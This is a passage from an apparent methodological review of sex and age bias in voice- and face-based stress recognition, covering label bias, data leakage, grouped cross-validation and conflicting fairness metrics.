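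Some voice features behave differently by sex. Menne and colleagues found a significant difference between women and men in how cortisol related to the Hammarberg index, a measure of the balance between low and high frequencies in the voice. They recommend two other spectral features that were more consistent across the sexes. No study has shown that selecting features on a skewed sample caused an accuracy gap in a working stress-recognition system.

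A shared threshold can also cause a gap after normalisation. If men's pitch rose by 4% under stress and women's by 8%, a threshold of 6% would detect stress in every woman and no man. This is plausible given the finding that men's voices change less. If researchers took such a threshold from an earlier study of women, it would miss more stress in men than in women even if their own sample was mostly male.

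#### Uneven tools

Stress systems usually rely on other software to measure the face or voice, and errors in those measurements carry over into their results. In the study of recording methods, the third resonance averaged 2,764 Hz for women and 2,512 Hz for men in recorded readings. In phone interviews it averaged 1,855 Hz for women and 2,010 Hz for men, which reversed the order. Throat length does not change enough during a phone call to explain these differences, so the most likely cause is the phone line or the measuring software.

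Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) review similar problems in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*. Telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, and noise-removal software can damage some speakers' recordings more than others. Most of their evidence comes from tasks such as speech recognition, but a stress-recognition system that takes phone calls would receive the same degraded sound.

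Even a simple setting can affect men and women differently. *The siren song of vocal fundamental frequency for romantic relationships* restricted pitch to between 75 and 300 Hz, treating anything outside that range as probable noise. A man with an average pitch of 120 Hz is far below the upper limit, but a woman whose calm pitch is 280 Hz would reach 302 Hz with an 8% rise, and the filter would remove the part of her speech that showed the stress.

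For faces, many researchers use OpenFace, a free program that measures action units. *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry* used it on parents and their adolescent children during a Trier test. Gupta, Vaikole and colleagues (2022) also used OpenFace's action units in *Audio-Visual Stress Classification Using Cascaded RNN-LSTM Networks*. Their system, trained on recordings of 24 actors, first recognises one of eight emotions, then classifies anger and disgust as stress. They report 91% accuracy on the actors' recordings. If such a system mistakes an older man's resting face for anger, it will also classify him as stressed. Their result doesn't show how often this happens, because the recordings are of acted emotions rather than of people under stress.

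#### Sex and age as shortcuts

A model can also infer a person's sex or age, which is easy to do from the voice, and use it in place of signs of stress. Asci, Costantini and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-Learning Analysis of Voice Samples Recorded through Smartphones*, had 261 healthy people hold a vowel for five seconds. With 20 features, their classifier separated young men from young women with an AUC of 0.965, and adults of 15 to 30 from adults of 40 to 85 with an AUC of 0.931. They seem to have chosen the features before splitting the data for testing, which would inflate these figures, but the difference in pitch between men and women is enough to make the result for sex believable.

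A model's ability to infer sex does harm only if sex also helps it predict the training labels, as it does in the invented dataset, where the base rates are unequal.

Lin and colleagues cite a study of vocal fold paralysis in which models used another kind of shortcut, relying on differences in length and loudness between patients' and healthy people's recordings. A stress model could plausibly use the speaker's sex as a shortcut, since voices reveal sex and women reported more stress than men in at least one large dataset. These studies don't establish that any stress model has done so.

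### Why age gaps may be worse than sex gaps

Age changes pitch less than sex does. In the Icelandic data, women's average pitch falls by 26 Hz between their twenties and age 60, while young women and men differ by about 100 Hz. If datasets covered age and sex equally well, sex would probably be the bigger problem for a system that relied on raw pitch.

Stress datasets underrepresent some groups and leave out others entirely. Women have 28% of the weight in StressID's average loss, while people over 50 have none in a dataset like ForDigitStress, where nobody was older than 31. Two models could have the same training loss but make opposite predictions from a 60-year-old's face, and there would be no way to tell from the training data which was right. Using either model on her would mean extrapolating, or assuming that a pattern continues beyond the range of the data. Giving older people more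 weight in training cannot fix this if the dataset doesn't include any.

If we again assume that stress raises pitch by 8%, a system trained on women in their twenties with the Icelandic average pitch of 223 Hz would learn to classify speech above about 232 Hz as stressed. At the average for her age, the 58-year-old nurse's pitch would be about 199 Hz when calm and 215 Hz when stressed, so the system would classify her as calm both times.

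A personal baseline would correct this if stress also raises pitch by about 8% in older women. The studies that de Lacerda Veiga and colleagues pooled don't show whether it does, because their participants were between 18 and 46. A baseline would help less with the face. It could account for a permanent crease but not restore an eyebrow movement that has become too small to measure. Illness adds to the problem. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga note that Parkinson's disease affects the rhythm and melody of speech and that Alzheimer's disease impairs facial expression, and a sample of students will contain almost nobody with either.

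The chest X-ray result is the best argument against expecting a large age gap, since that model did equally well on older patients without any in its fine-tuning data. However, Alloula and colleagues had first trained it on a random sample of the X-rays, which would have included older patients. Fluid around the lungs, which the model was trained to detect, may also look much the same at 30 and at 70. In stress recognition, researchers have no settled correction to use in place of recordings of older people, because the published curves differ even on how a calm voice changes with age.

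## How stress labels differ between groups

A classifier can only learn stress as its labels define it. If stressed women are more likely than stressed men to be labelled "stressed", recording more men will not remove this bias, because the new recordings will be labelled with the same bias.

Chatzaki and Tsiknakis describe the main sources of stress labels and their weaknesses. Labelling by task assumes that everyone finds the task stressful. Self-report depends on how well people judge their own stress and whether they will admit to it. Observers can judge only from what they see and hear. Researchers can also measure cortisol or heart rate, which people cannot easily control, but cortisol varies with meals and the time of day.

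### Cortisol, reported stress and heart rate

In the Trier test, men's cortisol usually rises more than women's. *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test* (Gu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) pooled 76 samples with 5,171 healthy adults and found a rise of 1.11 standard deviations in men and 0.54 in women. On average, men went from 8.6 to 17.2 nanomoles per litre and women from 7.1 to 10.9. A label that required a rise of 5 nanomoles per litre would count the average man as stressed and the average woman as calm. Dividing by each person's baseline would not remove the difference, since men's average doubled while women's rose by about half.

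The direction of this difference is more certain than its size. Each sample contained only one sex, and the 76 samples came from 65 articles, so at most 11 articles supplied both. Most of the comparison is therefore between women in one laboratory and men in another. Liu, Ein and colleagues (2017) pooled 34 studies with 640 women and 710 men in *Sex differences in salivary cortisol reactivity to the Trier Social Stress Test*. They also found higher cortisol in men, both at its peak and during recovery, but they attribute part of the difference to variations in method, such as when researchers took the samples. Correcting for studies missing because of publication bias lowered Gu and colleagues' average for both sexes together from 0.93 to 0.55, but how the correction would change the gap between the sexes is unclear.

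Individual studies conflict on whether men and women differ in their cortisol response to stress. *Regular exercise is associated with emotional resilience to acute stress* and *Acute and delayed effects of THC on memories of stress* both report a larger response in men. *Sex differences in emotional and physiological responses*, with 32 women and 30 men, reports no reliable difference, and neither does *Stress, rejection, and hormones*. Studies this small can easily miss a real difference. The result may also depend on where women are in their menstrual cycle. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that women's cortisol is lower than men's in the first half of the cycle and similar in the second, but most of the studies they pooled did not record cycle phase. *Is HPA axis reactivity in childhood gender-specific?* reports that 13 of 21 studies using social stress tests on children found a sex difference,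 and in some of them girls responded more strongly.

Self-reports tend to differ in the opposite direction. In *ForDigitStress*, Becker, Heimerl and André (2023) evaluated the online job interview used for the dataset of the same name with 29 women and 16 men. The women reported more stress, significantly so at three of the six ratings. The paper gives these differences as 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations, though its test statistics imply about 0.8 to 1.2, which is still large. The sexes did not differ significantly in cortisol or in alpha-amylase, a salivary enzyme that also rises under stress.

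One of those three ratings came before the interview started, and the women's ratings did not rise significantly more than the men's. So a fixed cut-off, like the 5 out of 10 in StressID, could label more women than men as stressed, while a label based on each person's change from their own starting point might not.

In *Multi-systemic evaluation of biological and emotional responses*, Man, Shao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 61 studies of the Trier test. They found that cortisol and negative mood were the most sensitive markers of stress, but evidence for a link between the two was mixed.

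Studies show no consistent sex difference in how heart rate responds to stress. *A low cortisol response to acute stress* reports no difference among older people. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor*, which used different stressors, reports a stronger response in women but cites earlier studies with conflicting results.

Age may matter more for heart-based labels. In *Acute stress impacts reaction times in older but not in young adults*, heart rate was 5.2 beats a minute higher in the Trier test than in a control condition for younger adults, but only 1.8 higher for older adults. A fixed heart-rate threshold would therefore label fewer older people as stressed, regardless of how stressed they felt. Few other results are available for comparison. Gu and colleagues could not analyse age because most of their participants were between 20 and 30, and Becker and colleagues excluded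 two people, aged 57 and 61, as statistical outliers.

### One dataset, three base rates

Shelke and colleagues publish the number of women and men labelled stressed in three datasets. In SAVSD, 21 of 34 women (62%) and 45 of 94 men (48%) were labelled stressed. The rates are closer in AVD (57% of women and 53% of men) and nearly equal in the speaking task of StressID (69% and 70%). If women and men in SAVSD were equally likely to be labelled stressed, a gap of at least 14 points would still occur by chance in about one sample in six. Even if the gap is due to chance, a model trained on SAVSD can use sex to help predict the stress label.

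The SAVSD label comes from seven questions based on the DASS-21, a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. Its stress questions are about experiences such as irritability and difficulty relaxing, and the standard version covers the past week. Shelke and colleagues gave their questions after the speech but do not say what period the answers were meant to cover. If it was the past week, the label describes the student's week rather than the two minutes on video. Students who had a bad week could then be labelled as stressed even if they were calm on video, and students who panicked only during the speech might be missed.

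Other labels would give the same 128 people very different base rates of stress. Everyone gave the speech, so labelling by task would count all of them as stressed. *Sex-specific interaction between cortisol and striato-limbic responses to psychosocial stress* reports that 32.3% of women and 77.8% of men had a clear cortisol response to a stressful task in a brain scanner. The last row of the table applies those rates to SAVSD, which has no cortisol measurements.

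| Label | Women stressed (of 34) | Men stressed (of 94) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | 34 (100%) | 94 (100%) |
| Questionnaire | 21 (62%) | 45 (48%) |
| Cortisol, using the scanner study's rates | 11 (32%) | 73 (78%) |

The women are labelled as stressed more often when the labels come from questionnaires, but the men are labelled as stressed much more often when the labels come from cortisol. The gap in the cortisol row is probably unusually large, because all the women in the scanner study used oral contraceptives, which tend to dampen the cortisol response.

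### How a model gains accuracy by detecting sex

Unequal base rates can affect a model's predictions, as work on depression shows. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used DAIC-WOZ, a set of recorded interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer, with depression labels from a questionnaire. In the training set, 24 of 63 women (38%) and 19 of 79 men (24%) were labelled depressed.

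Suppose that some quality of the voice is twice as common in depressed people as in others. For a woman who has it, the odds of being depressed rise from 24:39 to 48:39, a probability of 55%. For a man who has it, they rise from 19:60 to 38:60, or 39%. A model that can distinguish women from men will therefore classify the woman as depressed and the man as not depressed, although the evidence from their voices is identical. This improves its accuracy on the training data. But in the test set, depression was almost equally common in women (7 of 24) and men (7 of 23), so adjusting for sex no longer helps and can cause errors.

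Hu and colleagues tried to remove the adjustment at the moment of prediction. They trained two components together, one that receives only the person's gender and one that receives gender and voice. To classify someone, they calculate

score = h(G, V) − h(G, c)

where G is the output of the gender-only component, V is the output of the component that also uses the voice, and h combines the two. In the second term a learned constant, c, replaces V, so this term estimates what the model would predict from gender alone. The method is called counterfactual because it asks what the prediction would have been without the voice.

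They tested it on two speech models. Their published scores fit only one set of counts for the 47 people in the test set:

| Model | Depressed women detected | Depressed men detected | Other women called depressed | Other men called depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, original | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 17 | 2 of 16 |
| First, corrected | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Second, original | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 17 | 1 of 16 |
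| Second, corrected | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

The first original model labelled women depressed 2.6 times as often as men (the disparate impact), and the second did so 1.9 times as often. After the correction the ratios were 0.72 and 0.75, so both models now labelled men depressed more often than women. They also detected a larger share of the depressed men than of the depressed women. Each model classified only one more person correctly after the correction, although Hu and colleagues present the method as improving both fairness and accuracy. A simpler method, dropping training participants until 19 remained in each combination of gender and diagnosis, brought the first model's ratio to 0.96, with one fewer correct answer.

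Whether a model should ignore the difference in base rates depends on where the difference comes from. Hu and colleagues treat the link between gender and depression as spurious, but they also cite evidence that depression is about twice as common in women. If that is right, gender carries some real information about who is depressed. If women are simply more willing to report symptoms, the model is learning a habit of answering questionnaires. The labels alone cannot separate these explanations, and the same is true of the 62% and 48% in SAVSD. (Unequal base rates also make some measures of fairness conflict with one another.)

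### What observers add

Observers' labels can also depend on how readily people admit to stress, because observers often start from self-reports. In ForDigitStress, psychologists marked visible signs such as very restless sitting, then added every moment that the participants had reported as stressful. This procedure gives women more stressed labels if they report more such moments, and it also gives men more if they fidget more when they are calm.

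Heimerl and colleagues report that the two psychologists agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.7 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This does not rule out bias, because two people who share a stereotype about how a nervous woman behaves will also agree. An observer who judged the speakers in Ristorcelli and colleagues' study by their behaviour could easily have rated one sex as more stressed, although women and men did not differ significantly in what they felt.

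The best evidence on how labels differ between groups comes from written text and concerns emotion rather than stress. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) report that annotators of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of the labels on men's texts and 23.6% of those on women's. They considered two possible sources of annotator bias. Annotators might hold stereotypes about how women and men write, or they might misread people whose habits of expression differ from their own, which would disadvantage women if most annotators were men. The study compared errors by the writer's gender and not the annotator's, so it cannot show whether male and female raters err differently.

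The main study used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people tag each post with their own mood, so it needed no annotators. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They counted an error when a classifier called a post positive but the writer's tag was negative, or the reverse. The error rate was significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and positive or negative mood. For individual mood tags, it was significantly higher for men in 115 of 144 combinations and significantly higher for women in none. Large language models, which were not part of the registered plan, showed the same pattern.

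Errors like these can make groups appear to differ when they do not. Suppose women and men are equally often sad, but a classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 37% of men's. It will find 11% more sadness among the women (0.70 ÷ 0.63). Smirnov and colleagues calculate that this effect exceeds 10% in almost half of their combinations of classifier and mood.

One possible explanation is that men put less of their emotion into words, and another is that they use the mood tags differently. Neither applies directly to faces or voices, where someone who writes little about his feelings may still look tense. The finding is most relevant to stress systems that analyse a transcript along with the sound.

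### What a second label can settle

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men take part in a study, and half of each group are stressed. All 50 stressed women report it, but only 30 of the 50 stressed men do. If these answers are used as labels, a model that predicts them perfectly will score 100% for both sexes while missing 20 of the 50 stressed men. A model that detects stress itself perfectly will score 100% for women but only 80% for men. Its apparent false positive rate for men will be 29%, because 20 of the 70 men labelled "not stressed" are stressed. Anyone who compared the two models' scores by sex would choose the first, even though only the second detects stress equally well in women and men.

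A model that matches biased stress labels equally well for each group may still recognise stress less accurately in one group than in another. A larger test set with the same kind of label would not solve this.

Testing a model against a second stress label can show whether a result depends on the first. If the model is less accurate for women than for men when tested against both self-reports and cortisol, the gap is harder to attribute to how women answer questionnaires. If the gap appears with only one label, researchers should report both results and avoid a general claim about accuracy for women.

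When two stress labels disagree, comparing them cannot show which is right. In Becker and colleagues' study, the women reported more stress than the men, but cortisol did not differ significantly between them. The women may have felt more stress than their cortisol indicated, or the men may have reported less than they felt. Setting a separate cortisol threshold for each sex would equalise the base rates, but this assumes that women and men were equally stressed. Keeping only the recordings on which both labels agree gives cleaner data, but it may remove more recordings of one sex than the other and leave out the ambiguous cases that a real product would have to handle.

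Cortisol also responds too slowly to label short segments of an interview. It usually peaks 10 to 30 minutes after a short social stressor, so it can help show whether the interview was stressful for someone, but not whether a particular ten-second question was.

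## Data splits and performance measures for testing each group separately

After choosing a stress label, researchers must decide which participants to test the model on and which errors to count. Either decision can hide a difference in accuracy between groups.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when information about the test data reaches a model during training. In stress recognition it usually comes from splitting clips at random. One person's clips then end up in both the training and test sets, so the model can score well by recognising that person's face, voice or microphone. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 fields.

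Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect on 195 voice recordings from 32 people, made to detect Parkinson's disease, not stress. They used the same model and the same number of folds (the parts into which the data are divided for testing), and changed only whether each person's recordings were kept in the same fold. The AUC was 0.89 when the recordings were split at random and 0.69 when each person's recordings were kept together.

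Leakage could be weaker or stronger in stress data than in Parkinson's data, depending on whether a person's label changes between recordings. A Parkinson's patient has the same label in every recording, so a model that recognises the patient can predict the label. Most StressID participants were stressed in some tasks and calm in others, so recognising one of them reveals only how often that person was stressed. SAVSD is closer to the Parkinson's data, because each student gave one speech and got one label. Shelke and colleagues cut each two-minute speech into 120 one-second windows and kept all of a student's windows on the same side of the split. If they had instead assigned 80% of the windows to training at random, a typical test window would have had about 95 others from the same student in the training set, all with the same label.

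Leakage can also hide a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the men and 60% of the women it has never seen. If the test set includes people from the training data, and each person has a single label, the model can get the label right by recognising the person. If it recognises 90% of the participants in each group, its accuracy rises to 98% for men and 96% for women. The gap shrinks from 20 points to two, although the model is no better at recognising stress in women.

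A subject-independent split prevents this by putting all of a participant's clips on the same side of the split. It is the right choice for a product that has to work on people it wasn't trained on. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that the correct split depends on what will be new when people use the system, so it can be proper to train a personalised model on its user's earlier recordings. *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (2025), which uses body sensors, reports results for unseen and familiar participants in separate tables, so readers can pick the one that fits their use.

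### Why random splits lose the women

Keeping participants whole does not guarantee that the test set contains enough women. In the supplement to the StressID paper, Chaptoukaev and colleagues describe eight random splits, each with 90% of the participants for training and 10% for testing. (This differs from the random split by task behind their main results.) Ten percent of 65 people is six or seven. If six are drawn at random from 47 men and 18 women, the probability that none is a woman is

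(47/65) × (46/64) × (45/63) × (44/62) × (43/61) × (42/60) ≈ 0.13

Another 33% of splits contain exactly one woman, so in almost half of all such splits, a result for women would be based on one person or could not be calculated.

Repeating the split has limited benefit. Over eight splits, there is about a 67% chance that at least one test set contains no women. Each participant also has a 46% chance of never being tested, so on average about eight of the 18 women would contribute nothing to the results. This may be acceptable when averaging over all participants, but a comparison between women and men would lose almost half of the smaller group.

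Leave-one-subject-out testing avoids the problem because it tests every participant once. Each of the 18 women gets a result from a model trained on the other 64 people. The method is common in stress research. *Deep Discriminative Feature Fusion of Convolutional and Attention-Based Recurrent Representations* (2026), for example, used it to recognise stress from heart signals and reported the average over all participants. To compare groups, researchers would average the women's and men's results separately.

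Accuracy can be averaged across participants, but sensitivity cannot always be, because it is undefined for a participant who was never stressed. For a participant who was stressed only once, it is either 0 or 100%. Training one large video model per participant is also slow.

Grouped cross-validation is a compromise. Researchers divide the participants into a few folds, train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. They can also stratify the folds so that each has a similar mix of people. If StressID were split into five folds of 13 people, stratified by sex, each fold would have three or four women and nine or ten men.

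Stratifying by age band and label as well as sex is harder because each added attribute divides the participants into smaller groups. In the StressID speaking task, only four of the 13 women are labelled unstressed, so at most four folds can include an unstressed woman. Adding two age bands may leave some groups with one person or none. Baygin and colleagues advise keeping all of a participant's data in one fold, even if that makes the folds uneven. Uneven folds do limited harm if the researchers combine the predictions from all folds before scoring them.

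None of these designs can test a model on an age group that nobody recorded. If a dataset has some older participants, researchers can train only on people under 40 and test on the rest to see how the model performs on an age group missing from its training data. This is a harder test than leave-one-subject-out, where the training data still include the other older participants. It is also more relevant to a product whose developers recorded only students.

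### A step-by-step procedure

1. List every participant with their sex, age band and labels, and assign whole participants to folds. Place the rarest combinations first, and save the list so that others can reuse it.
2. Set one fold aside. Use only the remaining participants for everything the system learns from data, including how to scale the features and which ones to keep.
3. Choose the model's settings by splitting those remaining participants into smaller inner folds, again without dividing anyone's clips.
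4. Apply any resampling or weighting to the training clips alone.
5. Fix the threshold for calling a clip stressed, using only the training participants.
6. Predict the clips in the fold that was set aside and store the predictions. Then repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other fold.
7. Pool the stored predictions, count the four kinds of outcome for each group, and calculate each measure once.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Datta and Miranda Soberanis tried to detect Parkinson's from gene activity in the blood of 59 people, using 50 of 22,277 measurements. The AUC was 0.998 when they chose the 50 using everyone's diagnosis, including the test participants', but 0.711 when they chose them within each training set. Filtering the measurements without looking at any diagnosis did not inflate the AUC. Voice studies often start with many more features than participants, so the same mistake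 could produce an excellent score for a group the model barely works for.

Step 3 can require a lot of computation. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 candidate settings, researchers have to train 405 models (80 candidates and one final model for each outer fold). That takes little time for a simple classifier on 84 facial features but a long time for a large video network, so researchers training a large network have good reason to try fewer settings.

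For step 4, Chaptoukaev and colleagues balanced some of their training sets with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending similar real ones, and left the test sets unchanged. Applying SMOTE before splitting the data could have blended test clips into some of the artificial training examples. Balancing the test set would also change the base rate, which would affect several of the measures below.

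Repeating the whole procedure with new folds shows how much the result depends on one particular division. Datta and Miranda Soberanis warn that shuffling the rows may not change the folds produced by GroupKFold, the basic grouped splitter in the Python library scikit-learn. They got the same folds all ten times, so they switched to a stratified version that shuffles the participants. Even with new folds, the repeats use the same participants and are not independent studies.

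#### What to pool

Pooling predictions across folds matters because error rates from small folds vary widely. If a fold contains only one unstressed clip from a woman, the false positive rate for women in that fold can only be 0 or 100%, and averaging five such rates is not very informative. Pooling gives a single false positive rate based on all the unstressed clips from women.

Pooled counts give more weight to participants with more clips. If one woman supplies 11 clips and another only two because the camera failed, the first counts 5.5 times as much. Baygin and colleagues also give a version in which each participant counts equally. When the numbers of clips are very unequal, both versions are worth reporting, with labels, because pooled counts describe a typical clip, while equal weighting describes a typical person.

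The advice on pooling does not apply to AUC, because AUC compares scores with each other and scores from different folds come from different models. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show how large the resulting error can be when each person supplies one labelled example. In the StressID speaking task, 37 of 53 people are labelled stressed. Leaving out a stressed person gives a training set that is 69.2% stressed (36 of 52), while leaving out an unstressed person gives one that is 71.2% stressed (37 of 52). A model that only predicts the training average will therefore give every unstressed person a higher score than every stressed person, so its pooled AUC will be 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

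Real models do this to a lesser degree. On random data, Austin and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.23 for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and 0.48 for two other methods. The effect was strongest when the data gave a model little information about the label. If a stress model is weaker for women, leave-one-out testing could therefore exaggerate the gap in AUC. To correct this, Austin and colleagues remove one random training example with the opposite label to the test example each time, which keeps the average training label constant. Across 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

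*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes another solution, which is to hold out one positive and one negative example together and check whether the model ranks them correctly. This compares only scores from the same model. For the nine stressed and four unstressed women in the speaking task, it means training 36 times, each time on everyone except the held-out pair.

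### Stratifying by difficulty instead of sex

*MUPA²S* used an unusual split that stratified its 58 participants by how hard each was to classify. Gkikas and colleagues estimated this difficulty by running leave-one-subject-out tests on everyone, then ranked the participants and divided them into four groups from hardest to easiest. They drew from all four groups to make sets of 38 people for training, eight for validation (choosing settings) and 12 for testing. The test set has three people from each group, so a lucky draw of easy participants cannot inflate the score.

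The labels are balanced too, because everyone did the same five neutral and six stressful tasks, but sex and age are not. The sample has 34 women and 24 men. Gkikas and colleagues list the participant codes in each set but don't give anyone's sex or age. If the 12 test participants were drawn without regard to sex, there was roughly a one in six chance that three or fewer of them were men.

Difficulty is not a substitute for sex or age, because it depends on the model that measured it. If the preliminary models worked badly on older women, those women would end up in the hardest group. The final test set would have the right number of hard participants, but readers could not tell from its overall accuracy that most of them were older women.

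Gkikas and colleagues also tested the final model on all 58 people using leave-one-subject-out testing. It reached 80.3%, compared with 69.6% on the 12 test participants. They don't explain the difference, but training on 57 people instead of 38 probably accounts for some of it. The larger run is more useful for a comparison by sex because it already contains a result for each of the 34 women and 24 men. These results only need to be grouped by sex.

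The study also shows why researchers have to choose settings without using the test set. Gkikas and colleagues tried five settings for how many video frames to skip. Their figure of 69.4% for facial video comes from the setting that did best on the test participants. The setting that did best on the validation participants scored 66.0% on the test participants, which is the fairer estimate of performance on new people.

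### One accuracy, two patterns of error

After pooling, each group has four counts. True positives (TP) are stressed cases that the model detects, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are unstressed cases that the model calls stressed, and true negatives (TN) are those it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 100 women and 100 men supply one clip each:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN |
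|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 54 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| Men | 26 | 14 | 6 | 54 |

The model is right about 80 women and 80 men. Most of the other measures differ:

| Measure | Formula | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 65% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 35% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 79% | 81% |
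| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 81% | 79% |
| Share predicted stressed | (TP + FP) / all | 68% | 32% |

The model misses 35% of the stressed men but 10% of the stressed women, and raises false alarms for 35% of the calm women but 10% of the calm men. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity that is commonly used to handle unequal labels, does not show these differences because it is 77.5% for both sexes.

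Three measures condense the comparison into a single number:

equal opportunity difference = |sensitivity of women − sensitivity of men| = |0.90 − 0.65| = 0.25

equalized odds gap = ½ × (|0.90 − 0.65| + |0.35 − 0.10|) = 0.25

disparate impact = share of women predicted stressed / share of men predicted stressed = 0.68 / 0.32 ≈ 2.1

Shelke and colleagues use the equalized odds gap to measure how far a model is from meeting the equalized odds requirement. They prefer this measure for stress because false alarms and missed cases both do harm. However, they report only accuracy, disparate impact and the equal opportunity difference, none of which isolates the gap in false positives.

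Some studies use ratios for every measure. Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues, in *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction*, divide the minority group's value by the majority's and accept ratios from 0.80 to 1.20. Dividing the men's values by the women's in the example gives 1.00 for accuracy, 0.72 for sensitivity, 0.29 for the false positive rate and 0.47 for the share predicted stressed, so the model passes on accuracy and fails on the rest. Ratios can also mislead. Sensitivities of 90% and 95% have a ratio of 0.95, well within the accepted range, yet the model misses stressed people in the first group twice as often (10% against 5%). Reporting both groups' rates avoids this problem.

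The gap between the sexes in the example could come from the shared threshold rather than from a weaker ability to detect stress in men's faces. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, both sets of results fit the same AUC, about 0.88. The model would then separate stressed from calm equally well in both sexes, but the threshold would be too low for women and too high for men. Comparing AUC by sex helps to distinguish a badly placed threshold from a model that has learnt less about one group, but AUC alone would not show the gap.

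### Measures for scores

Many products show a score instead of a yes or no. If the score is a probability of being stressed, it should be calibrated, which means that among people who get a score of 0.7, about 70% really are stressed. Calibration by group requires this of women and men separately:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

Here Y = 1 means stressed, R is the score and G is the group. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, argue that a fair score should be similarly calibrated in each group and should also separate positive from negative cases similarly well. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every woman the women's base rate of stress and every man the men's is perfectly calibrated in each group but cannot distinguish stressed from unstressed people within either group.

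Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting the scores into bins and comparing the average score in each bin with the share of people in it who were stressed. Petersen and colleagues warn that the usual estimates make a model look worse calibrated for small groups than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a score of 0.5 to ten women and 100 men, the observed share of stressed people will differ from 50% by chance, on average by 12 points among the women and four among the men. Anyone comparing groups of unequal size should use a corrected estimate, such as the one Petersen and colleagues propose.

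If the score is a level of stress, such as StressID's self-ratings from 0 to 10, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error:

MAE for group g = the average of |predicted − reported| over the group's clips

Mean absolute error ignores the direction of the errors, so researchers should also report the mean signed error, the average of predicted minus reported stress. Suppose a model rates every woman one point too low, but rates half of the men one point too low and the other half one point too high. The mean absolute error is 1 for both sexes, but the mean signed error is −1 for women and 0 for men, because the model consistently understates only the women's stress.

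An error of one point is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a second Parkinson's dataset, with about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, Datta and Miranda Soberanis predicted disease severity from the patients' voices, age and sex. For unseen patients the mean absolute error was 9.12 points, while predicting the training average gave 8.91. Another common measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average. It was 0.105 with leakage and −0.037 without. R² should be compared between groups with care, because if women's stress ratings vary less than men's, the same typical error gives a lower R² for women.

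### Why the criteria conflict

The model in the example looks fair by its predictive values. When it labels someone as stressed, it is right 79% of the time for women and 81% for men. But it looks very unfair by equalized odds. Both descriptions are correct, and a better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect, because 60% of the women are stressed and only 40% of the men.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this for scores. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, stressed people have the same average score in both groups, and unstressed people have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

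The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average score of its stressed members and b the average score of the others. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average score equals its base rate:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This rearranges to

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If a and b are the same for women and men, so is the left side, and the base rates must therefore be equal. The exception is a perfect model, where a is 1, b is 0 and the left side is undefined.

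A similar equation for yes-or-no predictions follows from the definitions in the table, with PPV as the positive predictive value:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) / PPV × p / (1 − p)

If developers set sensitivity and positive predictive value to 80% for both sexes, the false positive rate is 30% for women and 13% for men. If they instead set sensitivity to 80% and the false positive rate to 20% for both sexes, the positive predictive value is 86% for women and 73% for men.

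Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or the model is nearly perfect. The conflict is therefore much greater in SAVSD, where the base rates of women and men are 14 percentage points apart, than in the StressID speaking task, where they are almost equal.

Despite the theorem, calibrated scores can coexist with equal error rates if the error rates describe the yes-or-no decisions made from those scores, as Petersen and colleagues point out. In the example, separate thresholds for women and men could bring both groups close to 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate without changing anyone's score, but the system would need to know each user's sex. Calibration is also compatible with equal AUC.

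### The case against disparate impact

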